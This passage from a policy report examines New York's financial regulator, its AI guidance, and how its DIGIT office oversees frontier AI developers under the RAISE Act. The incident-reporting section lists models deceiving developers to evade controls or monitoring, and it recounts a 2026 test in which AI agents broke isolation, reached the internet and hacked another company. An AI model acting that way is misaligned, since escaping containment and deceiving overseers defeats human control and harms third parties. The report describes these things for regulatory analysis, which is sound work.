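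Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024) has a misleading headline, because DFS did not change the regulation. It issued a letter explaining how firms could use the existing cybersecurity rules against new risks. DFS has a separate cybersecurity division, and the evidence that the Research and Innovation Division worked on the letter comes from Asrow's later testimony, which lists it among the guidance Asrow developed. Asrow described joint work with the insurance staff but not with the cybersecurity staff. The division has a stronger claim to the third document on Asrow's list, which is guidance on customer service at virtual currency companies and covers the use of AI to deal with customers.

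On 21 May 2026 DFS issued two more letters, one on frontier AI models (the most capable models) and one on measures for a period of heightened cyber threat. DFS warned chief information security officers that some frontier models could make it faster to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). It urged firms to strengthen their security before these capabilities spread. The letters again imposed no new legal requirements, but Willkie advised clients in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* (2026) that DFS expected concrete steps.

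In a notice that September, DFS told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, as Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported. A risk assessment is a firm's own analysis of the threats to its systems and how well its controls protect against them. For example, a bank might have assumed that an attacker would need weeks to find a flaw in its payment software. If a new model could find one in an afternoon, the bank would have to reconsider how quickly it fixes flaws. DFS also told firms that month, possibly in the same notice, to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider. DFS had not asked for this in its earlier guidance on vendors, according to Pape's *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (2026). The division has no documented part in either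 the May letters or the September notice.

All of this guidance covers how financial firms use AI or defend themselves against it. An insurer can refuse to buy a model it cannot test, and a bank can repair its software faster when a stronger model appears. But DFS cannot use the guidance to tell a developer how to train a model, what to test before release or how to contain it. Its powers in those areas come from the RAISE Act.

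### Questions about AI agents

In the week of 30 November 2026, Asrow issued a request for information about AI agents that deal with consumers. These agents can carry out tasks, such as buying a product or cancelling a subscription, as well as answer questions about them. Asrow had raised the subject in June at a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, the difficulty is deciding who is responsible when an agent acts with little human oversight and something goes wrong.

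The request has four groups of questions, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026):

- use cases, benefits and risks
- data use and training
- agents' actions and the controls on them
- cybersecurity risks that agents pose

Asrow said the answers would inform future policy to protect consumers, support financial institutions and markets, and promote economic growth. The division has no documented role in the request, although its work on innovation policy covers the subject.

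The request covers agents deployed by AI developers and fintech companies as well as by banks and insurers, so DFS is looking beyond the firms that its earlier AI guidance addressed. DFS also wants to know who pays for an assistant's recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). For example, an assistant might compare a customer's spending with the fees on a dozen credit cards and recommend one, and the customer might never find out if the card's issuer had paid for that recommendation.

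## How DIGIT will oversee frontier AI developers

### How the job came to DFS

The bill the Legislature passed in June 2025 gave the main oversight role to other agencies. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it would have required developers to make their unredacted safety plans available to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the Attorney General, and to hire an outside auditor every year.

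Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed with legislators to amend the bill, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law on frontier AI. Government Technology reported that by the time she signed, the plan also included an oversight office inside DFS.

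The name DIGIT came from Hochul's State of the State address on 13 January 2026. She proposed a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" to coordinate the state's work on AI models, social media, algorithmic pricing, chatbots and other subjects. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of the office's structure or authority.

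The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 is much narrower than the January proposal. It replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act and dropped the annual audit. It refers only to an "office" within DFS that implements the Act, without naming DIGIT, so the wider digital remit proposed in January has no basis in this law.

On 21 September, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

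Official reasons for giving this work to a financial regulator are hard to find. The legislative findings in the bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026) explain why the state wants standard disclosures and prompt incident reports, but not why DFS should receive them. Two possible reasons can be inferred from the Department's existing work. DFS already receives reports of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period as in the RAISE Act, and it already charges companies for the cost of overseeing them. Both reasons concern administration more than AI. Alston & Bird point out that the Act gives DFS direct authority over large AI developers outside financial services, which is new for the Department.

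### DIGIT and the Research and Innovation Division

DIGIT is a separate office from the division. The Act makes DIGIT report to the superintendent, so both come under Asrow, who used to run the division. Neither the Act nor news reports of DIGIT's launch mention any other link, such as shared staff, managers or computer systems. Gilman came from outside the Department. DFS may still have lent DIGIT people from the division or elsewhere, since somebody presumably prepared the office before its first full-time employee arrived.

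### Who registers and what it costs

The Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The Act exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

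Only large frontier developers have to register. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a very large company counts as large. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers does not have to register, but it must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases.

To register, a company files a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what it must contain:

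- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its main owners
- three people whom DIGIT can contact

A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or a model changes owner. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. None of the listed items concerns the models themselves, though DIGIT can use the form to ask for more information.

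The registered companies also pay the full cost of administering DIGIT, divided into "pro rata shares." The Act does not define these shares, whereas DFS has a detailed formula for virtual currency companies. If, hypothetically, DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each, but shares based on revenue could leave one company paying most of the bill. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, even though DIGIT has to review their incident reports too.

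### What developers publish and what they report to DIGIT

Companies meet many of the Act's requirements by publishing documents on their own websites. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

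The company reviews its framework every year. When it releases a new model, it publishes a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The final Act omits the earlier bill's provision making the full text available to state officials.

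DIGIT receives two kinds of confidential report directly. The first is a summary of any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must send this summary every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts. Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that these summaries matter because developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

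The second is the critical safety incident report, which all frontier developers must file. The text of the Act from the New York State Senate lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
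- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), advises that the developer must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but DIGIT can choose whether to review them.

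The definitions leave out some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but according to Narayan, they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If a similar event in 2027 injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, only the deception category could apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the agents had deceived it or merely exploited a gap in its defences, and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A cautious company would probably report the event, but another could reasonably argue for not reporting it.

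The public will see little of what DIGIT receives. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. It seems meant to exempt the quarterly summaries too, but the clause cites section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error. DIGIT must allow only authorised staff to see reports on internal use. From January 2028, it will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that gives anonymised, combined information about incidents and recommends any changes to the Act.

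DIGIT can also write regulations. The Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, or a duty to send it the frameworks that companies already publish. The Act's section on rulemaking covers implementing existing duties and additional disclosure, which is narrower than Alston & Bird's description of DFS as charged with setting standards for model safety. In September, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Requiring developers to build one would probably take a new law.

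### Two sets of penalties

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company a penalty of $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, and can demand any unpaid assessments. A developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that must register, could face a $90,000 penalty for filing 90 days late, or about 0.018% of its revenue.

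The Attorney General can seek larger penalties by suing a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Grounds for suing are failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. Wiley counts the disclosure statement among the required documents, so a company that did not register could face both penalties. Together, they would cost the company in the example at most $1.09 million for a first violation, about 0.2% of its revenue.

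The Attorney General can also sue when a company breaks its own framework, so the company's published promises become legal duties. But each company writes its own framework, and it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the Act's section on the Attorney General's penalties covers only large developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

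On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to enforce the RAISE Act. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that ASSET will also help enforce the state's chatbot laws, a subject that Hochul's January proposal had included in DIGIT's remit. James's office also runs a whistleblower portal for technology workers, so it may learn of problems that companies do not report.

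### A ban without a clear way to stop anyone

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The section gives DIGIT no power to order a company to stop, although the requirement resembles licensing. DIGIT can only impose the daily penalty and collect what the company owes. The Attorney General's section likewise provides only for lawsuits to recover money.

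The Act preserves remedies under other laws. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and James's office might try to use it against an unregistered developer, though nobody has tested this. When DIGIT opened the portal, a spokesperson declined to give specifics about enforcement against companies that do not register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

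The contrast with virtual currency is large:

| | BitLicense | RAISE Act registration |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | DFS must approve the company before it does business | None; the company files a statement and pays its share |
| Examination | At least once every two calendar years | None in the Act |
| Capital | The superintendent sets an amount for each company | None |
| Fees | $5,000 to apply, then annual assessments under a formula | A share of DIGIT's costs, with no formula in the Act |
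| Power to stop a business | DFS can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence | A ban on operating unregistered, but DIGIT can impose only financial penalties |

The lack of capital rules matters least, because those rules mainly protect customers' money. The lack of examinations matters more, because DFS examiners found the weaknesses at Coinbase by inspecting the company's own files and controls, while DIGIT will mostly see what developers choose to write about themselves. DIGIT can send questions to the contacts a company registers to receive them, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the company to hand over its test results.

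A lighter system has some advantages. DIGIT cannot delay a model's release with a slow approval, the way DFS delayed BitLicense applicants for years. It also avoids giving official approval to a model its staff could not properly judge.

### Who will read the reports

Reading these reports well takes technical knowledge. Suppose a company states in its summary that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A specialist would ask how hard the testers tried to get that help, whether they removed the model's safeguards first, and whether anyone with laboratory experience judged the answers. A reader without that knowledge might check only that the company had included an assessment.

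The Act sets no minimum number of staff or technical qualifications for DIGIT. News reports of its launch gave no headcount, budget or list of the specialists it is seeking. The charges on developers should give it a steady income, which could help it compete with AI companies for staff. So far, the clearest evidence of its expertise is the appointment of Gilman, whose background in compliance suits setting up registration and reporting. DIGIT will need other people to judge the tests.

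Some of that help may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched at the state university in Binghamton on the day the portal opened. The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the center's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them or use them to get dangerous results.

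The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding. Capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, so it is hard to tell from the total how many researchers the centre can employ. Access to models and documents may be a harder problem than money. The Act does not entitle the centre to test unreleased models, and DIGIT must restrict reports on internal use, which could keep some of the most useful documents from the centre's researchers. They can study published frameworks and released models without permission, but they will need DIGIT or the companies to cooperate if they want to study anything else.

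### Sharing reports with other states

Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would give New York a secure channel without new legislation. The Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California has had its own law on frontier developers since January 2026 and Illinois will have one from 2027, so officials in several states could compare what the same company had told each of them.

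The idea is sensible and would make good use of DFS's position as a financial regulator, but it has a legal weakness. New York's exemption covers requests under New York's freedom of information law, and a state that received a report would have its own public records law. DIGIT would need to be sure that the report was protected there too, or developers might respond by putting as little as possible in their summaries.

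### The dispute with the White House

President Trump opposes separate state rules for AI. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws. States that did not comply also risked losing federal money for broadband. Canceling a state law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order, so Fox-Sowell's description of the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws is too strong.

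When Hochul introduced Gilman in September, a White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". She had already answered the patchwork argument at the December signing, when she said the Act builds on California's law to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to CIO Dive.

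Hochul's answer is right about the documents that companies publish. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can write each document once. Her answer is less convincing on other duties. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Illinois will require independent audits, and New York adds its own registration and charges. A company with $500 million in revenue could meet the shortest deadline everywhere without much difficulty, but the differences will grow if more states pass their own laws.

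If the federal government sets incident-reporting rules at least as strict as New York's, the Act allows DIGIT to let companies follow those rules and send it copies of their reports. Congress could also override state laws altogether, as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act proposes. In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the draft. Governor Hochul plans more state regulation. On 24 November, after signing a five-year moratorium on sales of toys with AI chatbots, she said AI would be a key topic of the next State of the State address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).
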